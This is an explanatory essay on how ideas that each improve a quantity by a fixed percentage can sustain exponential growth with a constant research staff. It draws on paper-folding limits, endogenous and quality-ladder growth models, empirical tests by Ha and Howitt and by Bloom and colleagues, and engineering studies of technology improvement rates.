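# Exponential progress from constant-percentage ideas: when a fixed number of researchers is enough

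## How multiplying by a fixed factor produces exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Money earning compound interest grows this way, and so do bacteria with enough food. Some technologies have improved exponentially for decades, and one explanation is that each new idea improves them by a constant percentage. For example, an idea might make a program run 5% faster whether the program was slow before or already very fast. If researchers keep finding ideas like that at a steady rate, the program's speed grows exponentially even if the number of researchers never rises. Economists and others who study technology agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how often this happens in practice.

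Ordinary paper is about 0.1 mm thick, and MathWorld's *Folding* notes that its thickness would double with every fold if nothing prevented it. Ten folds would make it about 10 cm thick. Forty-two would make it about 440,000 km thick, more than the distance to the Moon (about 384,000 km), and the last fold would add half of that thickness. By contrast, adding 42 more sheets to the original, one at a time, would make a stack 4.3 mm high.

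An additive idea raises a quantity by a fixed amount whatever its current level, like adding a sheet to a stack of paper. A multiplicative idea raises it by a fixed percentage of its current level, like folding the paper. Suppose a program completes 100 tasks per second. One team finds additive ideas worth 5 tasks per second each, and another finds multiplicative ideas worth 5% each. Either team's first idea would raise the program's speed to 105 tasks per second.

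| Ideas found | Additive (+5 each) | Multiplicative (+5% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 150 | 163 |
| 20 | 200 | 265 |
| 50 | 350 | 1,147 |
| 100 | 600 | 13,150 |

The gap is easy to miss after ten ideas, but after a hundred the second program is more than twenty times as fast as the first. The first multiplicative idea added 5 tasks per second and the hundredth adds about 626, though the hundredth need not be any cleverer.

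*Is Science Slowing Down?*, a Slate Star Codex blog post about a conference on research productivity, recounts an example from the economist Michael Webb. If someone discovers a material that allows transistors to be 5% smaller along one dimension, about 5% more of them fit on a chip. The discovery makes room for five more transistors on a chip that held a hundred, and about 50,000 more on a chip that held a million.

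### Doubling times and straight lines

About 70 ideas that each raise a quantity by 1% will double it, since 1.01 to the 70th power is 2.007. Adding the percentages would give only a 70% gain. The other 30 points arise because each idea also increases the gains from earlier ones. For growth over time, 70 divided by the yearly percentage is roughly the doubling time in years, so a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years.

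The 70 comes from logarithms. The natural logarithm of a number, written ln, is the power to which the constant e (about 2.718) must be raised to give that number. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since ln(xy) = ln x + ln y. Doubling a quantity therefore always adds ln 2, or 0.693, to its logarithm, whether the quantity goes from one to two or from one million to two million. A 1% idea adds ln 1.01, or 0.00995. Dividing 0.693 by 0.00995 gives 69.7, the number of 1% ideas needed for a doubling.

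Write A for performance, the quantity that researchers are trying to improve, and q for the factor per idea, the number by which one idea multiplies A. A 5% idea has q = 1.05. If A starts at A₀, then after n ideas

A = A₀ × qⁿ, and so ln A = ln A₀ + n × ln q.

The second equation describes a straight line, because each idea raises ln A by the same amount, ln q. If ideas arrive at a steady rate, ln A also rises at a steady rate. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical scale, equal ratios cover equal distances, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on this scale, while on an ordinary scale it looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot up.

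*Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's economics prize, plots income per person in Britain and the United States since 1800. Both charts show dips and swings, but their most striking feature is the long climb. The Academy puts typical growth in industrial countries today at about 1–2% a year, a rate at which incomes double every 35 to 70 years.

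Exponential growth can be slow, because "exponential" describes the shape of the growth rather than its rate. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner never experiences a wealth explosion.

The yearly change in ln A, or log growth, is close to the ordinary percentage increase when both are small, but the gap widens as they get larger. For example, Slate Star Codex describes Moore's Law, the long-running trend in the number of transistors on a chip, both as a doubling about every two years and as growth of 35% a year. A quantity that ends each year 35% larger takes 2.3 years to double. The two descriptions agree if the 35% is log growth, because the doubling time is then ln 2 (0.693) divided by 0.35, or 1.98 years. Log growth of 35% corresponds to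 an ordinary yearly increase of about 42%.

### The growth identity

If each idea adds ln q to the logarithm of performance, the growth in a year depends only on how many ideas arrive in that year. That number is the number of researchers, S, times the number of ideas each of them finds. Hence

**yearly log growth of A = S × ideas per researcher per year × ln q.**

If 100 researchers each find one idea every ten years, together they find 100 × 0.1 = 10 ideas a year. If each idea improves performance by 2%, it adds ln 1.02, or 0.0198, to the logarithm of performance. Log growth is therefore 0.198 a year, or about 20%, which is equivalent to an ordinary annual increase of 21.9%. Performance doubles every three and a half years. With the number of researchers fixed at 100, it reaches about 7 times its starting level after ten years, 52 times after twenty and 380 times after thirty. In reality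 the ideas would come irregularly, perhaps six in one year and fourteen in another, so the line on the logarithmic chart would wobble around the same slope.

Doubling the staff to 200 would double the growth rate, to about 40% a year in log terms. A constant staff produces constant *percentage growth*, so its yearly contribution keeps getting bigger in absolute terms. This can seem odd at first, because in most kinds of work a constant staff produces a constant output, and a larger staff is needed to produce more.

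The identity also compares a percentage with a count of people. According to Slate Star Codex, Webb defended this by saying that a discovery is naturally a percentage change in transistor size, so the number of discoveries, and with it the number of researchers, should be compared with the percentage. He was answering many people at the conference who objected that the number of transistors on a chip and the number of people working on them had both grown exponentially, so one could compare the two curves directly and conclude that nothing had changed.

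He is right if ideas are multiplicative, meaning that each one multiplies the number of transistors by a fixed factor. If ideas were additive, the objection would succeed. Each researcher would contribute a fixed number of transistors per year, so a constant staff would produce a straight line on a chart with a linear scale. Exponential growth would then need an exponentially growing staff, even if every researcher remained as inventive as before. The choice of units therefore depends on whether an idea in fact adds a fixed number of transistors or multiplies the existing number.

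Exponential growth continues if the number of researchers, the ideas each finds per year and the factor per idea all stay constant. Each view in the debate disputes one of these conditions. Economists who use quality-ladder models, in which each innovation multiplies a product's quality by a constant factor, deny that the number of researchers has to grow, while other writers doubt that this number determines the growth rate at all. Those who think that each further percentage takes more research deny that each researcher keeps finding as many ideas per year. There is also doubt, illustrated by the objection to Webb, about whether an idea is worth a fixed percentage.

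For growth to stay exponential, only the product of the three terms has to stay constant. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and research productivity, which is growth per researcher and so combines the last two terms of the identity. They report that the effective number of researchers has risen substantially while research productivity has fallen sharply. Because a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other, a straight line on the chart doesn't show whether a fixed number of researchers would have been enough to produce it.

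### What each fold costs

Nobody has folded a sheet of paper 42 times. According to Science News' *Folding Paper in Half—Twelve Times*, people often said that a sheet could be folded only seven or eight times, however large or thin it was. Britney Gallivan, a high-school student in Pomona, California, took up a teacher's challenge to reach twelve and worked out what limits the number of folds.

Her explanation starts from the curved edge of the fold. Paper has thickness, so some of its length goes into wrapping around the layers inside, and that length no longer contributes to the flat part. Korpal (2015), in *Folding Paper in Half*, goes through the derivation. Let t be the thickness of the sheet. The first fold uses up a semicircle of radius t, which has length πt. The second bends two layers, one around a radius of t and the other around 2t, and uses πt × (1 + 2). The third bends four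 layers and uses πt × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4). In general the nth fold bends 2ⁿ⁻¹ layers, with radii that run from t up to 2ⁿ⁻¹t. Adding up all the folds gives the minimum length of paper for n folds in a single direction:

L = (πt/6)(2ⁿ + 4)(2ⁿ − 1).

For one, two and three folds, the formula gives 1, 4 and 14 times πt, which matches the running totals of the semicircles (1, 1 + 3, 1 + 3 + 10). For seven and twelve folds, it gives 2,794 and 2,798,250 times πt, the same multiples that Science News lists. With paper 0.1 mm thick, six folds need at least 22 cm of paper, seven need 0.88 m and twelve need 879 m. An ordinary A4 sheet is just under 30 cm long, so it should allow six folds in one direction but not seven.

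Five extra folds multiply the length by about a thousand, or roughly four each time. Gallivan states in Guinness World Records' *How many times can you actually fold a piece of paper?* (2025) that each further fold takes four times the length. This is because a new fold bends twice as many layers as the last one, around curves that are on average about twice as wide. The ratio approaches four as the folds continue, rising from 3.5 between the second and third folds to 3.997 by the twelfth.

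On 27 January 2002 Gallivan folded a single piece of tissue paper 4,000 feet (1,219 m) long in half twelve times. Guinness World Records' *Most times to fold a piece of paper* credits her as the first person to make the ninth through twelfth folds. In *Folding a Paper Strip to Minimize Thickness*, Demaine, Eppstein and colleagues (2014) treat the record as an experimental confirmation of her model. Korpal gives the thickness of the tissue as 0.0033 inches, for which the formula requires about 2,417 feet for twelve folds and about 9,700 for thirteen. Her strip was long enough for twelve folds but far too short for thirteen, which is consistent with the model. But it was also about 1.7 times the minimum length for twelve, so the feat doesn't show how closely a real folder can approach the limit.

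A later attempt suggests that some slack is necessary. MySouthborough's *Ten miles of toilet paper* reports that students at St. Mark's School in Massachusetts tried to fold 13,000 feet of toilet paper thirteen times, but the last fold flopped open. They then used 54,000 feet and claimed success. But according to KBIA's *Record Folders*, they had first stacked the paper in 64 layers, which their teacher counted as six folds. Gallivan objected that they had also taped it together from separate rolls.

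*A comparative study of crumpling and folding of thin sheets* (2012) considers the force needed to fold a sheet rather than the length. If the layers don't slip against one another, each fold doubles the thickness of the wad and makes it eight times as stiff. By the sixth fold, the force required is on the order of kilonewtons, more than a person can exert. The study concludes that six or seven folds is the limit for a sheet of any size. Gallivan's twelve folds show that this can't be true of every sheet, and Korpal denies that a person's strength sets the limit. In both accounts, though, the requirement for each fold grows by a constant factor.

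Every fold doubles the thickness, but each successive fold requires more paper. A sheet would have to be about 107,000 light-years long, roughly the width of the Milky Way, to be folded 42 times. In the growth identity, q stays at 2, while the number of folds per metre of paper, the counterpart of ideas per researcher, falls sharply.

A hypothetical mill makes 879 m of 0.1 mm thick paper every year and adds it all to one strip. Each year, the owners unfold the strip and refold it as many times as its length allows. The first year's paper is enough for twelve folds. The strip is long enough for a thirteenth fold after four years, a fourteenth after sixteen and a fifteenth after sixty-four. Because the mill adds the same length each year, the greatest thickness the owners can reach grows only about as fast as the square root of time. To gain one fold every year, and so make the thickness grow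 exponentially, the mill would have to quadruple the strip's total length every year.

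## The view that a constant number of researchers is enough

In the simplest view of research, a fixed number of researchers finds ideas at a constant rate, and each idea brings the same percentage improvement. The Roots of Progress, a blog about technology and growth, gives the example of thirty researchers who each find one idea a year worth 0.1%, producing growth of about 3% a year. Economists built similar growth models around 1990 and had reasons to think the assumptions plausible.

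Many ideas bring a percentage improvement because people can apply them to everything they already make. A manufacturer who learns to make transistors 5% smaller, as in Michael Webb's example, can shrink every transistor on the chip. Similarly, suppose a country's steel mills produce 80 million tons a year and an engineer finds a way to get 1% more out of each furnace. If every mill adopts it, annual output rises by 800,000 tons. The next 1% improvement adds 808,000 tons, because it also applies to the extra steel.

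It is harder to think of an idea that would add a flat 800,000 tons no matter how much steel the country made. A government grant or a one-time discount from a supplier saves a fixed sum, but a company can't grow for long this way. A cheaper process saves money on every ton, so it saves more as the company expands.

This explains why each new idea might keep yielding the same percentage improvement, but not why researchers should keep finding ideas at the same rate. Explaining that requires a theory of how research produces ideas.

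### Romer's stock of designs

Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Romer calls such goods nonrival. Suppose a company designs a computer disk drive and builds a factory to make it. To double its output, the company needs a second factory and more workers, but not a second design. If it also doubles the engineering time and gets a drive with 50% more storage, it produces three times as much storage from twice the inputs.

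Researchers also benefit from earlier ideas. A patent can stop a competitor from making an invention, but other inventors can still study the patent and learn from it. Romer compares an engineer working today with an equally educated one working a century earlier. The modern engineer gets more done because she can use all the solutions that people found in between.

In Romer's model A is the number of designs that exist, and researchers produce new ones in proportion to A:

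new designs per year = α × S × A,

where α is a constant and S is the amount of research. (Romer measures S by the education and training of the people doing research rather than by counting heads.) Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

**yearly growth of A = αS.**

With 100 researchers and α at 0.0002, growth is 2% a year. When 1,000 designs exist, the researchers produce 20 new ones a year, or one for every five researchers. When 10,000 exist, the same 100 researchers produce 200 a year, or two each.

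A new design here is an additive idea because it always raises the count by one, so each design adds a smaller percentage than the last. Growth stays exponential because the rate at which researchers find designs rises exactly as fast as the percentage added by each design falls.

### Quality ladders

In quality-ladder models, each idea improves a product by a constant percentage, and each researcher finds ideas at a constant rate. *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (Grossman and Helpman, 1989) gives the example of recorded music, which moved from the gramophone to the phonograph and then to the compact disc. Every product in the paper's model has a ladder of possible qualities, 1, q, q² and so on, with the same q for all products. Entrepreneurs race to reach the next rung. The winner takes over the market and earns a profit until somebody else produces a better version.

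Klenow (2025), in *Sustained growth through creative destruction*, traces the term "creative destruction" for this process to the economist Joseph Schumpeter in the 1940s, and economists often call the models Schumpeterian. The models fit much of what companies do. Grossman and Helpman cite survey evidence that firms spend 59% of their research budgets on improving products, 28% on developing new ones and 13% on new processes.

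Discoveries in these models arrive at random, so one can calculate only the average growth rate. Let μ be the average number of innovations that one researcher finds in a year. In a short time dt, each researcher has a probability μ × dt of finding one, no matter how long ago the last one was found. If the researchers don't duplicate one another's work, the probability that one of S researchers finds an innovation in that time is μS × dt. The number of innovations they find over t years, N, is random with an average of μSt.

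Since each innovation adds ln q to ln A, the total rise over t years averages μSt × ln q. Dividing by t gives the growth identity again, but as an average:

average yearly log growth of A = μS × ln q.

Since μ and ln q are constants, so is their product. If we call it α, the growth rate is αS, as in Romer's model.

For example, 40 researchers who each find one innovation every ten years will find four a year on average. The table shows a simulated run of ten years with q = 1.05 and performance starting at 100. The random numbers are successive pairs of digits of π after the decimal point. The first pair is 14, so the first year has two innovations, which is the 14th percentile of a Poisson distribution (the distribution of N) with an average of four.

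| Year | Innovations | Performance | Performance with exactly four a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 110 | 122 |
| 2 | 2 | 122 | 148 |
| 3 | 7 | 171 | 180 |
| 4 | 5 | 218 | 218 |
| 5 | 3 | 253 | 265 |
| 6 | 7 | 356 | 323 |
| 7 | 6 | 476 | 392 |
| 8 | 3 | 552 | 476 |
| 9 | 3 | 639 | 579 |
| 10 | 4 | 776 | 704 |

Growth varied between 10% and 41% a year, even though the number of researchers and the value of each innovation stayed constant. The researchers found 42 innovations instead of the expected 40, so log growth averaged 20.5% a year instead of 19.5%. Luck affects the average less over longer periods, because the standard deviation of the number of innovations is 16% of the expected number over ten years and 5% over a hundred.

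A lucky year puts performance on a permanently higher path, because nobody forgets the extra innovations. Aghion and Howitt (1990), in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, therefore find that the logarithm of national output follows a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each period by a random amount with a constant average. In their model, one innovation improves every product at once. Grossman and Helpman instead assume so many products, each with its own innovation race, that good and bad luck cancel out and the economy grows smoothly.

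### The assumption behind constant growth

All these models assume that research doesn't get harder as technology improves. The difficulty exponent, β, measures how much harder it gets: when A rises by 1%, growth per researcher falls by β%. With A starting at 1, the growth rate becomes

yearly growth of A = αS ÷ A^β.

If β is exactly 0, A drops out of the right-hand side and a constant S gives constant growth. Suppose growth starts at 2% a year and the number of researchers never changes. With β = 0, A is 7.4 times its starting level after a century and is still growing at 2%. With β = 0.1, A is 6.2 times its starting level after a century and is growing at 1.7%, and after a thousand years growth has fallen to 0.7%. With β = 1, A has only tripled after a century and growth is already down to 0.7%. A negative β is also a problem for the theory. With β = −0.1, research gets slightly easier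 as technology improves, and A becomes infinite after 500 years.

Romer writes that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the assumption partly because it made the mathematics easier and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing. He says that whether they are diminishing is an empirical question that this kind of theory can't resolve. He also argues that what happens at very high levels of A matters little for his purpose of finding out what affects the growth rate. That defence is reasonable if β is 0.1, since a century of growth then looks almost the same as with β = 0, but it fails if β is close to 1.

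There is also an economic argument that β could be 0 even if each innovation takes more resources than the last. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, point out that technological progress gives researchers, like factory workers, more equipment and makes them more efficient. Suppose an economy with a constant population produces $1 billion a year and spends 2% of it on research. If an innovation costs $1 million, the economy gets 20 a year. Technology later doubles both output, to $2 billion, and the cost of an innovation, to $2 million. At 2% of output, research spending rises to $40 million, so the economy still gets 20 innovations a year.

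The number of researchers hasn't changed in this example, although spending has doubled. Bloom and colleagues allow for this by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the "effective" number of researchers. If wages double along with output, the effective number stays the same. But the argument holds only if the cost of an innovation rises no faster than A, which isn't guaranteed to be true.

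### Permanent effects and the problem of scale

If growth equals αS, a government can raise the growth rate permanently by paying for more researchers. A permanent subsidy that increases their number by 10% would raise growth from, say, 2% to 2.2% a year. Income would then be 2% higher after ten years than without the subsidy and 22% higher after a century, and the gap would keep widening. Bloom and colleagues treat this permanent effect as equivalent to constant research productivity. If research productivity fell as A rose, the same subsidy would raise growth only temporarily, though income would remain higher than without it.

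In these models, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate, which does not match the historical record. According to Slate Star Codex, the American economy grew at about 2% a year in 1930, and the number of American researchers has since increased about 25-fold. If growth had risen in proportion, it would now be about 50% a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned roughly $50 million in 2018.

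The economist Charles Jones made this objection formally in 1995. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but output per person and total factor productivity (TFP, the part of output that labour and capital don't explain) were not growing any faster. Ha and Howitt accept that this evidence effectively refuted the early models, though they defend a later version of the same theory.

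### More product lines

The later version came from Peretto, Young, and Dinopoulos and Thompson in 1998, and from Howitt in 1999. Their explanation is that a larger economy makes more kinds of products, so its researchers have more things to improve. If the economy has M product lines and divides its researchers equally among them, the quality of each grows at

yearly growth of quality = α × S/M.

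Suppose an economy has ten product lines and 1,000 researchers, 100 on each line, and its products improve by 2% a year. The population doubles, and it now supports twenty product lines and 2,000 researchers. Each line still has 100 researchers and still improves by 2% a year. Research on each line is as productive as before, but someone who looked only at the totals would see twice as many researchers producing the same growth and conclude that each had become half as productive.

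M is expected to grow because more people means more potential entrepreneurs to start new products. Some evidence supports this. Bloom and colleagues, who reject the theory's conclusion, note that Peretto cites a large literature in which product variety rises with population, both over time and across countries.

In this version, growth depends on the *share* of people or income devoted to research. A subsidy that raises the share still raises growth permanently, but a larger population no longer does. A constant number of researchers is now enough only for a single product line, so an economy with a growing population and range of products needs more researchers every year to keep its growth rate steady.

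The theory now needs two exact conditions instead of one, which Jones calls a "double knife-edge". β must be 0, and the number of product lines must grow exactly in proportion to the population. If product lines grew more slowly, each line would have more and more researchers, and growth would accelerate. A small departure would have little effect, however. If product lines grew by 0.9% for every 1% of population growth, a doubling of the population would raise a 2% growth rate only to about 2.14%. Ha and Howitt also consider the strictness of the conditions an advantage, because a theory with fewer adjustable numbers is easier to refute.

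### Ha and Howitt's test

In a 2007 paper in the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*, Ha and Howitt compared this theory with semi-endogenous growth theory, in which β is above 0 and steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. They used American productivity data from 1950 to 2000 and figures for research in the United States and in the G5 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain).

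The first evidence for this view comes from trends. TFP growth averaged 1.4% a year and had no significant trend. The number of researchers kept rising, but its growth rate fell more than threefold. If productivity growth depended on the growth rate of research, it should have slowed too, at least eventually. The share of American GDP that went to research stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% from 1957 to 2000. The product-line theory predicts this combination of a stable share and stable growth.

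But the agreement depends on measuring research by spending. When Ha and Howitt counted people instead, they found that the share of American workers doing research had clearly trended upward. It roughly doubled over the half-century on their fitted line, and in the simplest product-line model that should have doubled growth.

Ha and Howitt next tested for long-run relationships between the series. Two quantities that both drift are *cointegrated* if some fixed combination of them stays within a stable range. In semi-endogenous theory, steady productivity growth implies that the logarithms of productivity and research input should be cointegrated. Ha and Howitt found no sign of this with any of their three measures of research. The product-line theory implies that research adjusted for the number of products, such as research spending divided by GDP, should stay within a stable range, and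 all seven of their adjusted measures passed a test for that. They acknowledge that failing to detect a relationship doesn't prove that none exists, especially with only fifty years of data.

Finally, they fitted both models to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and used them to forecast productivity up to 2000, given the actual research figures for the later years. Over twelve such exercises, the semi-endogenous model's average error was almost twice the other model's. It kept predicting a slowdown while productivity growth was rising. But over the whole period, neither model fitted the data much better than a straight line.

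### Answers to the test

The result depends partly on whether military and space research is counted. It made up more than half of American research spending in some years, and its rapid expansion in the 1950s and early 1960s affects the trends. When Ha and Howitt excluded it, the share of GDP going to research rose significantly over the period, contrary to the product-line theory. The growth rate of the number of civilian researchers no longer had a significant downward trend, which removed one of the main difficulties for semi-endogenous theory. Ha and Howitt grant that the civilian trends alone favour semi-endogenous theory. But their cointegration and forecasting results still favoured the product-line theory, and they think it wrong to exclude military research when so much of the computer and aircraft industries grew out of it.

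The forecasting test also ends in 2000, when American productivity had been growing strongly for several years. Bloom and colleagues cite Robert Gordon's argument that the fast growth from 1996 to 2004 was temporary, and they mention slower growth in the following decade. A model that predicted a slowdown would probably have done better if the test had ended later.

The economist Herzer criticises the statistics behind the product-line theory's main success in the cointegration tests, the finding that the research share stays within a stable range. A test for this has to allow for the influence of earlier years on later ones. If it allows for too few years, a drifting series can wrongly appear stable. Herzer used methods designed to avoid this and other problems and found strong evidence for semi-endogenous growth.

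Other studies have reached different results. Saunoris (2011), in *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications*, repeated the comparison with American data from 1960 to 2007 and again favoured the product-line theory. *Accounting for Productivity Growth*, which examines South African manufacturing, finds support for the theory only in chemicals, machinery and transport equipment, and basic iron and steel. The theory may therefore describe some industries better than others. National totals are a weak guide because statisticians don't observe the number of product lines directly and must use population or GDP instead.

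Bloom and colleagues test the product-line theory by studying individual products. If the theory is right, a constant number of researchers working on one product should be able to improve it by a constant percentage every year. But they report that research productivity fell sharply in nearly every case they examined, including single products such as computer chips.

A defender could reply that long-run growth comes from inventing new kinds of products, as when electric power followed steam, so it doesn't matter if each kind becomes harder to improve. Bloom and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from new ones. A is then the number of products, as in Romer's model, and its growth rate should rise with the total number of researchers. The growth rate didn't rise, and in this case new product lines can't explain why.

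## The view that the technology sets the pace, not the number of researchers

Some engineers attribute a technology's exponential rate of improvement to how it is built rather than to how many people work on it. In their records, each technology improves by its own steady percentage every year.

### Steady rates in many technologies

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, studied 28 technological domains. A domain is a group of products that do the same job using the same body of knowledge, such as MRI scanners or electric motors. Performance is usually the useful output per unit of a limited resource, such as the energy a battery stores per cubic metre. In all 28 domains, a straight line fitted the logarithm of performance against time well. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) gives the range of rates as 3.1% to 65% a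 year. If these are log growth rates, performance doubles about every 22 years in the slowest domain and every 13 months in the fastest.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used costs instead of performance and collected records for 66 technologies. A few of them show how widely the rates differ:

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in cost | Time for cost to halve |
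|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 17 months |
| Solar panels | 34 | −10% | 7 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | about 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | cost rose |

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, as Aghion and Howitt do with national output. To test this, they made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to twenty years ahead, each by extrapolating the average of the previous five yearly changes in a technology's cost. Once they allowed for some correlation between one year's random shock and the next, the errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the model predicts.

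But they did this only for the 53 technologies that had improved by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped include corn, crude oil and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable because they wanted to know how predictable improvement is where it happens, but it means their forecasts can't show that technologies in general improve exponentially.

Many of the records are also short, and twenty years of progress don't guarantee another twenty. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) shows eleven data series with 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus. AI Impacts picked these out by eye and was looking for cases where progress had stopped, so they can't be used to estimate how common plateaus are.

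Most technologies have no such records. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, therefore estimated improvement rates from patents. They sorted about five million American patents into 1,757 domains and calculated how central each patent was, meaning how often it lay on a chain of citations connecting other patents. Among 30 technologies with measured rates, those with more central patents had improved faster. Singh and colleagues used this relationship to predict the rate for every domain.

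The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. The average is 19%, and more than 60% of domains are below 12.5%. The top figure is somewhat suspect, because if it is log growth, performance would multiply almost tenfold every year, and none of the 28 domains that Magee and colleagues measured improved by more than 65% a year.

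### Why interactions slow progress

One explanation for why chips improve so much faster than engines is that changing one part of an engine tends to upset the others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple model of this, in which a technology has many components, each with its own cost. In each attempt at improvement, designers change a randomly chosen component, which forces changes in d − 1 others. All d components then get new costs, drawn at random. The designers keep the new version if those d costs add up to less than before, and otherwise go back to the old one.

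Suppose that d = 1, so no component affects any other, and that every new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a component costs 0.1, a random replacement has a one in ten chance of being cheaper. If it costs 0.05, the chance is one in twenty. A successful attempt halves the component's cost on average, however low the cost already is, so successes are multiplicative ideas, but they become rarer as the cost falls.

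With d = 3, designers have to replace three components together. If each costs 0.1, the total is 0.3, and the chance that three random costs add up to less is 0.3³ ÷ 6, or one in 222. If each costs 0.05, the chance is one in 1,778. Halving the cost therefore makes success eight times rarer, compared with twice as rare when d = 1. Each success also cuts the total by only a quarter on average, compared with half when d = 1.

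In the long run, cost is proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/d. The table sets the cost after the first 1,000 attempts at 100 and assumes this rule already holds.

| Total attempts | Cost with d = 1 | Cost with d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 79 |
| 8,000 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 64,000 | 1.6 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10 |

Each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by 50% with d = 1 and by 21% with d = 3. McNerney and colleagues note that a cut of about 20% is common in real records. In their general formula, the exponent is −1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component and equals 1 in this example.

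Cost falls as a power law in the number of attempts, not exponentially, and each success takes more work than the last. If designers make 1,000 attempts every year, the cost with d = 3 halves between the first year and the eighth, but doesn't halve again until the sixty-fourth. If performance is the inverse of cost, the difficulty exponent β is γd, which is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second.

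Exponential improvement is still possible if the number of attempts grows exponentially. If total attempts double every year, the cost falls by 50% a year with d = 1 and 21% a year with d = 3. The design determines how fast the technology improves for a given growth in attempts, but the number of attempts has to keep growing.

Real designers don't choose at random, and McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than one who does. Also, not every learning process follows a power law. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives an exponential curve for learners whose situations are all alike and a power law for those who keep meeting rare ones. But its theory is about practice and doesn't test how research responds to effort.

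### How Basnet and Magee get an exponential

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, combine McNerney's interactions with a growing pool of ideas, which are working principles that inventors can carry from one kind of design to another. For example, trapping light inside a glass fibre is useful in telecommunications, microscopes and fingerprinting. The Wright brothers borrowed principles when they compared controlling an aeroplane to balancing a bicycle and studied how birds used their wing tips.

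In the model, every idea gets one chance per time step, on average, to combine with another, and each pair has a 25% chance of producing a new idea. A pool of 1,000 ideas forms 500 pairs, which produce 125 new ideas. The next step starts with 1,125 ideas and produces about 141 more. The pool grows by 12.5% per step, or 11.8% in log terms.

The combinations would eventually run out if inventors could use each basic principle only once in any new idea. Ten basic principles allow 1,023 combinations, and twenty allow about a million. In Basnet and Magee's model, science therefore adds new basic principles from time to time, and better instruments help science advance. In simulations that started with only five principles and added new ones slowly, the pool stagnated repeatedly, and its average growth fell to about a third of the normal rate.

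Each technology turns the growing pool into better performance at its own rate. If the pool grows by 1%, the number of ideas that a technology can successfully absorb grows by 1/d %. The value of those ideas depends on scaling, or how strongly performance responds to a change in the design. Making the features of a chip 10% smaller allows about 37% more computation in the same volume, because performance varies with the inverse cube of their size. Making a blast furnace 10% larger gives only about 10% more capacity per dollar. The result is

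**yearly log growth of A = growth of the idea pool × scaling ÷ d.**

If scaling ranged from 1 to 3 and d from 1 to 6, the fastest technology would improve 18 times as fast as the slowest. The measured rates differ by a factor of about 22, so scaling and d could plausibly account for most of the range. But Basnet and Magee compared scaling in only a couple of cases, and they say a proper test would need at least ten domains.

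The idea pool grows exponentially in the model because every idea gets a new chance to combine at each step, so the number of attempts grows with the pool. This requires inventors to make more than ten times as many attempts after twenty steps as at the start. If they could make only 500 attempts per step, the pool would reach 3,500 ideas instead of about 10,500, and its growth would by then have slowed from 12.5% to 3.7% per step.

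Romer's equation has the same form but needs only a constant number of researchers. Basnet and Magee say that inventive effort has to increase, citing the roughly exponential growth of patents, research spending and engineering graduates. Their model may explain why chips improve faster than engines, but it gives no reason to think a fixed research staff could have kept either improving exponentially.

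### Testing the effect of interactions

Ideally, one would count interactions from engineers' charts of which components affect which. Few such charts are public, so Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, looked for signs of interactions in patents. They took the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 domains and counted six words: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". Per 100,000 words of text, these words were most frequent in patents for aircraft and electric power transmission and least frequent in those for CT scanners and superconductors.

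Domains with fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. This fits the theory, but an inventor might write "fail" or "disadvantage" about almost any difficulty, so the count may show only that technologies with more problems improve more slowly. Basnet and Magee also found that the correlation held up in random subsets of 14 domains. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one or two unusual domains, but it doesn't establish what the words measure.

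### Does effort matter?

Magee and colleagues measured effort by patents, revenue and cumulative production. If effort drives progress, performance should follow effort at least as closely as it follows time. Performance followed time closely in all 28 domains, but it followed patents equally closely in fewer than half of them. It kept growing exponentially even in domains where the number of patents didn't.

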